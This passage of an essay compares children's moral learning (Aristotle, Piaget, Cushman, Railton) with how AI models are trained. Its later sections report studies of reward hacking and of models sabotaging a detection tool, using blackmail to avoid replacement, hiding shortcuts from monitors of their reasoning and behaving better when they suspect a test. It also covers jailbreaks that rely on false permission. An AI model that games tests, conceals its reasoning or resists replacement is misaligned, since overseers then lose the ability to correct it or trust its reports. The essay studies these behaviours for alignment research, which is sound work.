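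He offers a similar explanation for the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody sacrifices one. Most people would switch the trolley to a track where it kills one person, but few would push a man in front of it. A model-based system would take into account that five deaths are worse than one in both cases. But people have learned since childhood that pushing someone tends to have bad results, and they haven't learned that about flicking a switch.

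Crockett (2013), in *Models of morality*, says children learn to avoid hitting because punishment and the victim's distress have followed it, and because adults warn them about it. Besides habit and thinking, she describes a third system, which she calls Pavlovian, that makes people hold back by reflex when they expect something bad. She also says thinking can retrain habit, because people can change the value they have stored for an act by imagining what it would lead to, without trying it.

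This complicates the evidence about explanations. When the father tells the girl that hitting hurts, she may imagine her brother crying, and that may make hitting feel worse the next time she is angry. If so, the explanation has worked by changing a habit. A behaviourist might count this as support for their view, but the girl had to understand the explanation for it to work. This also eases Peters's paradox a little, because people can use reason to shape a habit as well as to question it afterwards.

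The theory has gaps. Cushman accepts that the aversion to incest is probably at least partly innate, and that people pass on explicit rules about acts, such as rules against eating pork, by telling each other. Ayars (2016) objects that people feel averse to many acts they don't consider wrong, so a moral judgement must involve something more. She also finds little evidence that people with different histories of reward and punishment judge differently. This lack of evidence is a serious gap for the mechanical reading too, which predicts that young children's conduct will follow those histories.

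### Intelligent feelings

In *The affective dog and its rational tale* (2014), Peter Railton argues that feelings come from a flexible learning system and are not fixed reactions to certain situations. He supports this in *Moral Learning* (2017) with research on rats in mazes. When a rat that knows a maze reaches a junction, activity in its brain's map of the maze briefly spreads down the paths ahead. While it rests, it replays routes through the maze, including shortcuts it has never taken. A rat that had stored only the values of past turns couldn't do this.

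Railton thinks people explore the social world in a similar way, by simulating what acts would lead to and how they would feel to others. A quick sense that something is wrong may then reflect much learning about who gets hurt. He counts learning as moral only if it meets conditions such as being impartial and not depending on any special authority. The second condition is close to the permission test, which most preschoolers pass for hitting.

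Railton's evidence from infants has held up less well. He cites research suggesting that infants evaluate characters from no particular person's point of view, which fits poorly with the 37-laboratory study and with Pepe and colleagues' results. Children's judgments about Zelazo's strange animals support him better. If the children had any immediate feeling against hitting, they could adjust or override it when they heard what hitting did.

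Feelings shaped by intelligent learning can still be wrong. Greene (2017) replies to Railton that even well-trained intuitions will often fail in cases where people disagree about morality, which are the cases moral philosophers most need to settle. *Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect* likewise argues that a sophisticated learning process doesn't by itself give philosophers a reason to trust its results. For the intelligent reading of Aristotle, this means that children need good examples as well as the ability to learn.

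Kristjánsson (2021), in *Reason and intuition in Aristotle's moral psychology*, argues that Aristotle wouldn't have accepted Haidt's division between quick feelings and slow reasoning. If a teacher lavishly praises a student whose work is worse than a classmate's, the classmate may feel jealous at once, but only because she thinks she deserved the praise more, and that thought depends on what she has learned about fairness. Kristjánsson compares quick and considered judgements to two goals by the footballer Lionel Messi, which draw on the same skills even though one is a snap shot and the other is the end of a planned attack.

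This fits Aristotle's view that feelings can respond to reason, but Kristjánsson goes too far in treating recent brain research as support for a single system. Cushman and Crockett describe two or more systems that rely on partly different brain circuits, but they agree with Kristjánsson that dividing the mind into emotion and reason is a mistake, since each system processes information and assigns value. The snap shot also doesn't show much about the rat that keeps pressing a lever for food it doesn't want.

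### The case for the mechanical reading

The evidence best supports the mechanical reading for prohibitions and for very young children. When boys were given no reason for a prohibition, early punishment worked better than late punishment, as Mowrer's theory predicts. Toddlers who frightened easily were more willing to leave alone a shelf their mothers had forbidden them to touch. At 16 months, mothers' insistence predicted their children's helping, but mothers' explanations didn't.

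Situational compliance gives the mechanical reading weaker support. It shows that outside control can produce good behaviour, but toddlers who cooperated only under pressure behaved no better when alone. Aristotle wanted a firm character, so a defender of the mechanical reading has to explain how control turns into a lasting motive. Harley's version, which includes a desire for honour, has the best chance of explaining this. It fits the boys in Kochanska's study who saw themselves as good and behaved accordingly, and it is close to Locke's advice about praise.

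As Vigani describes the dispute, Curzer thinks that punishment and fear of it drive habituation at first, with shame taking over later, whereas Burnyeat stresses the pleasure that a learner comes to take in good acts. Each may be partly right, since discomfort seems to help children stop doing things, while pleasure does more to explain why they start. The fearful toddlers were no more willing than others to clear up, and toddlers look happy when they give treats away.

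Even Harley's version has trouble explaining how children behave once they can follow a reason. When Parke gave boys reasons, they resisted temptation better, and the timing of the buzzer mattered much less. A learner who cares only about what people honour should let the most honoured authority decide what is wrong. Yet most of the devout children Nucci and Turiel interviewed said that stealing would be wrong even if God commanded it.

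### The case for the intelligent reading

Parke's experiment is also among the best evidence for the intelligent reading, because he controlled which boys heard a reason and then watched what they did alone. Chernyak and Kushnir add evidence that choosing to give up something they want makes children more generous than giving under orders does. What a reward means to the child matters too, since the certificates discouraged drawing only in the children who had drawn to get one.

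The evidence that explanation works on its own is weaker. Reasoning alone did no better than most other responses in the mothers' diaries, and Staub's explanations had little effect on kindergarten children. Defenders of the intelligent reading can reply that they never recommended lectures and think children learn by acting with a reason in view. The better results do tend to combine action with reasons, but most of the effects are small, and having a choice made no difference to the three-year-olds in Rapp's related experiment.

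The intelligent reading nevertheless describes children better from about age three. By then they treat harm differently from broken conventions, respond to reasons they can understand, and judge unfamiliar acts by their effects. Conditioning still affects them, as it does adults who flinch at hitting a doll, but it leaves too much of their behavior unexplained. For children under two, the evidence does little to show which reading is right, because a warm "thank you" can both reward an infant and inform her.

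### What Aristotle meant

Most of what Aristotle meant by habituation happens to people who can already think about what they are doing. Vigani points out that in the *Politics* Aristotle rules out lessons before the age of five, recommending games and stories instead, and lets children spend the next two years watching the lessons they will later take. Aristotle also thought that habituation should continue into adulthood. A defender of the mechanical reading could limit it to those first two years and say that children begin to reason at three, but the reading would then leave out most of habituation.

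Psychology can't settle whether Aristotle knew this about children. Kristjánsson thinks Sherman reads Aristotle as giving reason a role from the start mainly because that makes his theory more coherent and more plausible today, and only secondarily because the text requires it. Kristjánsson himself follows Burnyeat in assuming a fairly mindless early stage, although he thinks feelings, as Aristotle understands them, are full of reason. Aristotle does say that children's education must use habit before reason, which fits Burnyeat's reading more easily.

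Kristjánsson is less convincing when he denies that Aristotle thought any virtue was innate, since Aristotle says in Book VI that people have natural virtue from birth. That passage fits the evidence better than Kristjánsson's interpretation does, because toddlers help others before anyone has trained them much. But an interpretation isn't correct just because it would make Aristotle right about toddlers. If Burnyeat has read Aristotle correctly, the experiments suggest that Aristotle, like Piaget, underestimated what young children understand.

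## Children as a model for trained AI

Engineers who train AI systems face much the same choice as the father of the girl with the truck. They can reward the behaviour they want, explain it, or do both. Alan Turing considered this choice decades before engineers faced it. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he suggested writing a program that resembles a child's mind rather than an adult's, and then educating it. He hoped a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", because the program would then be fairly easy to write.

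Turing's machine would learn partly by operant conditioning, from signals that stood for reward and punishment. Turing pointed out that the machine needn't feel anything for this to work. But he thought rewards and punishments could only be part of its education, because they carry so little information. He imagined a child learning to recite "Casabianca" through a guessing game in which every "no" was a blow. The poem's first line, "The boy stood on the burning deck", has 27 letters. Picking one letter out of 26 takes about 4.7 yes-or-no questions, so a pupil who knew no English would need about 127 questions for that line alone.

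Turing therefore wanted a second, "unemotional" channel, through which the teacher could give instructions in some language. One version of his machine would accept everything the teacher said as true and start its homework as soon as it was told to. It would learn quickly but fail the permission test, because if the teacher said that hitting was fine today, it would have no grounds for disagreeing.

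### Training and raising

Developers now train language models in an order Turing didn't expect, with language first. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous collection of human writing. Developers then train it to imitate examples of good answers. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. The scoring system may be a test that computer code has to pass, or a second model that imitates human judges. So a language model has processed a lot of writing about kindness and cheating before it gets its first reward. It also picks up values that nobody chose. *Alignment Plausibility* (2026) notes that several models have given stigmatizing answers about mental illness.

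In *From Model Training to Model Raising*, Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) think developers add values too late, which they compare to putting lipstick on a pig. They propose raising a model somewhat as people raise a child. Existing models would rewrite the training text as the experiences of a single "I", so instead of the bare text of *Moby Dick*, the new model would get an account of someone sitting down to read it. The "I" would have teachers, friends and relatives, the lessons would progress from simple to difficult, and good values would be present from the first word.

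Aydin and colleagues offer a proposal without experiments. They accept that comparisons with people can mislead, but say that humans are the only example we have of a generally intelligent creature being given values. Their sample lesson in kindness isn't very encouraging, because Kohlberg would have scored its reasoning as stage 2. In the lesson, a grandfather tells the "I" that if it is kind to others, they will be kind to it, and the "I" agrees.

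*Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026) connects this proposal with Turing's and adds explicit rules that a computer can check. Each rule has a priority, and the program ranks two actions by the highest-priority rule on which they differ. Suppose an attacker asks where somebody is. Telling the truth breaks the rule about protecting life (priority 100), and lying breaks the rule about truthfulness (priority 50), so the program ranks the lie higher but still records it as a violation. If two actions tie, the program reports the choice as undecided. The results could then be used in a model's training.

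Drechsler and Plump have built the checker but haven't yet trained a model with it. They acknowledge that the checker can't tell whether a remark is manipulative, because something else has to label the remark first. Aristotle thought that no set of precepts covers particular cases, and most of what his learner acquires by practice would be used for that labelling. Learning ranked rules from rewards and penalties is difficult even in simple worlds where the labels are given. In *MoralityGym*, Rosen, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested standard methods on 98 versions of the trolley problem and reported serious limitations.

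### Rewards and cheating

A model that learns from rewards sometimes finds a way to earn them without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a model that has to write code that passes a test may write a program that quits before the test runs. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that a model that learned such tricks on coding tasks from Claude's real training also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When they asked it to work on a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the tool 12 per cent of the time. When the training instructions said that hacking was acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting, the model hacked just as much, but most of the other misconduct disappeared.

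In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced both results with Llama, a model that anyone can download. They rewarded it for passing 103 coding tests that were deliberately wrong, so cheating earned rewards. They measured misconduct in simulated conversations and in two office scenarios, where the model could blackmail someone to stop a monitoring system or frame a colleague for breaking the law. They also tried training the model, before it received any rewards, on documents that defended cheating.

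| Training | Cheated on the tests | Misconduct elsewhere (higher is worse) |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards alone | Yes | 0.25 to 0.36 |
| Rewards, with instructions that called cheating acceptable | Yes | Close to models that never cheated |
| Documents defending cheating, then rewards | Yes | 0.37 to 0.55 |

The first two rows resemble the overjustification effect, since in both cases what the reward was for changed what the learner took from it. The comparison isn't exact, because the certificates for drawing changed how much children wanted to draw, whereas the instructions changed how the model behaved in unrelated tasks. The model's behavior is closer to Lepper's honesty result, where resisting a toy may have changed how children saw themselves. A model has been trained on many descriptions of cheats who also lie and sabotage, so rewarding it for cheating may make it more likely to lie and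 sabotage too. If the instructions allow the cheating, it no longer fits those descriptions.

A behaviourist has a simpler explanation. A pigeon that gets grain for pecking only when a light is on will learn to peck when it is on, and the instructions may work like the light. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found evidence for this. The researchers trained models on bad behaviour with a prompt that excused it. The models then did well on ordinary tests, but misbehaved when a prompt contained a statement similar in form to the excuse, even one with the opposite meaning. A model that had understood the excuse shouldn't react that way. The effect was weaker when models learned from their own answers, as they do in reinforcement learning, so it may matter less in commercial training. Jose and Stastny also cite a replication by Satvik Golechha and colleagues in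 which inoculation prompting had no measurable benefit.

### Penalties and concealment

Punished children may learn to avoid getting caught. In 2011, Victoria Talwar and Kang Lee compared three- and four-year-olds at two West African schools, one of which used harsh physical punishment. After peeking at a toy they had been told not to look at, the children at the harsh school were more likely to lie about it and lied more convincingly. The families had chosen the schools, so other differences between the families could explain the result.

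An accident at Google provided a cleaner comparison for AI. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to find out what a model is doing. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to this reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), adds that signs of reward hacking in the answers rose by 26 per cent. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the scorer, talk of hacking stayed about the same, so the penalty was probably responsible.

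This was a small run that didn't contribute to any released model, and even at the end the model openly discussed most of its shortcuts. The figures also don't show that it was trying to hide anything. A child who lies about peeking knows roughly what the adult will think, but the penalty may just have made the model less likely to use certain words. The effect for a developer is much the same either way. Google cites the run to explain why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

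### Training with reasons

The best-known attempt to give a model reasons is the constitution for Claude that Anthropic published in January 2026. It describes how the company wants Claude to behave and mostly explains why, though a few prohibitions, such as the one on helping to make biological weapons, apply whatever anyone says. One of its arguments resembles Bem's. If training made Claude recommend professional help whenever people mentioned their feelings, even when it wouldn't help them, Claude might generalize from this and conclude that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to.

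A fair test of this approach would train two copies of a model on the same good behaviour and give only one of them the reasons. Most of the relevant experiments did not make this comparison. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported training two models to reason about a set of principles against secretive behaviour. The rate of covert actions in test scenarios fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent in one model and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent in the other. But the models' outputs also referred more often to the possibility of being in a test, which may explain part of the improvement.

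Dubiński and colleagues came closer to the right comparison, though they studied bad behaviour. They trained models to tell obvious lies under a prompt that excused lying. Cues from training later set off less misconduct when the training answers had included written reasoning, but they still set off some.

Jose and Stastny's first experiment is the most direct evidence that a model can learn a reason without acting on it. They trained a model on about 56,000 documents, including an invented history of how safety researchers came to welcome the discovery of loopholes. The model then described reward hacking favourably, kept to this view in debates and approved of its own cheating. Yet once it learned to cheat for rewards, it behaved worse in other situations than a model that had never seen the documents. Jose and Stastny think that documents can create a new association but can't easily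 override an old one, such as the link between cheating and bad character. In a second experiment, they used documents to link reward hacking with particular ethical views, and models that learned to cheat adopted those views. The result of the first experiment resembles that of Cushman's, in which people reacted physically to hitting a doll that they knew couldn't be hurt.

However, the documents gave the model a poor reason for bad behaviour. A child whose father spent a year telling her that cheating helps everybody might also learn to repeat the argument and behave badly. Jose and Stastny cite two other studies from 2026 that are more relevant to whether good reasons work. Khursheed and colleagues found that adding similar documents to training on a constitution brought no improvement. Korbak and colleagues found that the effects of teaching values at this intermediate stage often didn't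 survive later training. These results are discouraging for model raising, though neither study rewrote all of a model's early training text, which is what Aydin and colleagues propose.

### How models differ from children

The biggest difference between children and models is that models encounter moral concepts in text before anyone rewards them. A toddler has to connect her mother's "no" with her sister's crying, but a model has already processed thousands of explanations of why hitting is wrong. This should make reasons easier to teach, because developers can state any reason and the model can work with it. Text can also change conduct without any rewards. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, preliminary work by Hu, Wright and colleagues, found that documents that only discussed Claude's tendency to cheat could make a model cheat more or less, depending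 on their content. But learning about morality from text also makes a model's explanations weak evidence about its character. A four-year-old who says that hitting would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it is probably not repeating Turiel's research, but a language model might be, because it has very likely been trained on accounts of his interviews.

Models also have no known counterpart to a toddler's concern for others, which is the analogy's greatest weakness. Hoffman thought that pointing to a crying brother works because the girl already feels some distress when he cries. A model can be told that an act hurts someone, but it isn't clear what would make that matter to it. Likewise, in Warneken and Tomasello's study, rewarding toddlers with toy cubes seemed to undermine a willingness to help that they already had. Before a model receives any rewards, it can imitate helpful and unhelpful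 people equally well.

A third difference is that a model in training has no real victims or peers, so nobody cries when it fakes a test result. Piaget thought that children learn fairness by arguing with equals. Developers can make models argue, but usually with copies of themselves. Hong and Yoon (2026), in *When Models Choose the Question*, had models play pupils discussing a philosophical children's novel, with the same model playing every pupil in a group. The questions they started with were varied, but 69 per cent of those they finally chose were either/or questions. The models weren't being trained, so this doesn't show what they would learn from such discussions, but a copy seems unlikely to provide the disagreement that Piaget had in mind.

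Finally, developers can retrain a model whenever they like. Aristotle wanted a firm and unchanging character, but a model's behaviour can change after a few hours of further training. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) warns that methods for instilling good values can instil bad ones too. Retraining also allows experiments that could settle many of the arguments about discipline at home if they were possible with children. Jose and Stastny could give four or five copies of one model each kind of upbringing and compare the results.

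### The four tests applied to models

Models often do badly on the unobserved test. In 2025, Aengus Lynch and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a scenario in which it could use blackmail to avoid being replaced. It did so 55 per cent of the time when it wrote in its reasoning that the situation was real, and 6.5 per cent of the time when it wrote that the scenario was a test. The comparison groups cases by what the model wrote, so it doesn't prove that suspicion caused the restraint. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* found that suspicion can increase scheming as well as reduce it, because a model sometimes reasons that the test measures its skill at deception and that it ought to pass.

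The problem persists in more capable models. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that newer models sabotaged code and assisted fraud in experimental scenarios. In September 2026, after real incidents during its cybersecurity tests, Anthropic said that its checks before release hadn't warned it of such severe misconduct. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues consider reward hacking a plausible cause of those incidents. They trained a Claude model to exploit rewards, and it had never carried out unauthorized cyberattacks before that training.

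Bad behaviour in trained models tends to spread too far to new cases, while good behaviour doesn't spread far enough. In MacDiarmid's experiment, cheating at coding led to sabotage, and later safety training in ordinary conversations improved the model's behaviour in conversations but not in longer tasks. Sometimes the spread depends on a superficial resemblance. Dubiński and colleagues trained a model on recipes, a fifth of which were seafood dishes containing poison. It gave no harmful answers when asked how to make a quick buck, but it gave them 4.3 per cent of the time when the question mentioned the maritime industry and 8.7 per cent of the time when a user was bored on a fishing trip. A fair comparison would be Watson and Rayner's infant, who shrank from a rabbit after learning to fear a rat.

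The revision test is as neglected for models as for children. Jose and Stastny's experiment comes closest, since the documents denied that cheating was a sign of bad character but the old association persisted. In a better test, researchers would give an agent a temporary rule and the reason for it, for example that it mustn't edit a database while a backup is running. They would then let it find out that the backup had finished, without mentioning the rule. They could compare models that had learned to follow such rules from rewards alone with models that had also learned the reasons.

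The permission test needs care, because permission should sometimes change a model's behaviour. Exploiting a coding test is wrong mainly because the developers don't want it, so it is closer to wearing pyjamas to school than to hitting. Anthropic reports that when the prompts in a model's training examples asked for such hacks, the model didn't learn to hack in general. Permission shouldn't matter for serious harm, but models are less reliable here. Aydin and colleagues say that even leading models are easy to jailbreak, which means getting round their restrictions with a cleverly worded prompt. Many jailbreaks rely on false permission, such as a claim that the user has special authority.

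Prohibitions don't always work either. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that agents sometimes cheat even while mentioning the instruction not to in their reasoning. In one study it cites, 72 per cent of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit rationale, which often presented the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. This resembles Haidt's comparison of moral reasoning to a lawyer looking for arguments to suit a client, except that the agents sometimes produce the argument before they act.

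### For and against the analogy

The strengths of the analogy are mostly practical. Turing noticed that the teacher of a learning machine would often know little about what was going on inside it, and parents are in the same position. Both reward the behavior they can see, which several ways of thinking could have produced. Research on children suggests checking three things that also turned out to matter for models: how the learner understood a reward, whether a penalty taught concealment, and how the learner behaves when nobody seems to be watching.

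Children and language models can produce similar results for different reasons, so a developer who relied on the analogy would sometimes expect the wrong thing. Burnyeat's learner knows that sharing is just before understanding why, whereas a language model can explain why before developers have trained it to act on the explanation. A good explanation from a child gives a parent some reason to think the child's upbringing is going well, but the same explanation from a model is very little evidence of what it will do. Aristotle makes a similar point in Book VII, where people who have just begun to learn a subject can string its phrases together but don't yet know it, because the knowledge takes time to become part of them.

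Researchers may eventually need the analogy to children less. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a way to measure which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common. If such measurements work on the largest models, developers could find out what a reward has changed instead of guessing from how it would affect a child.
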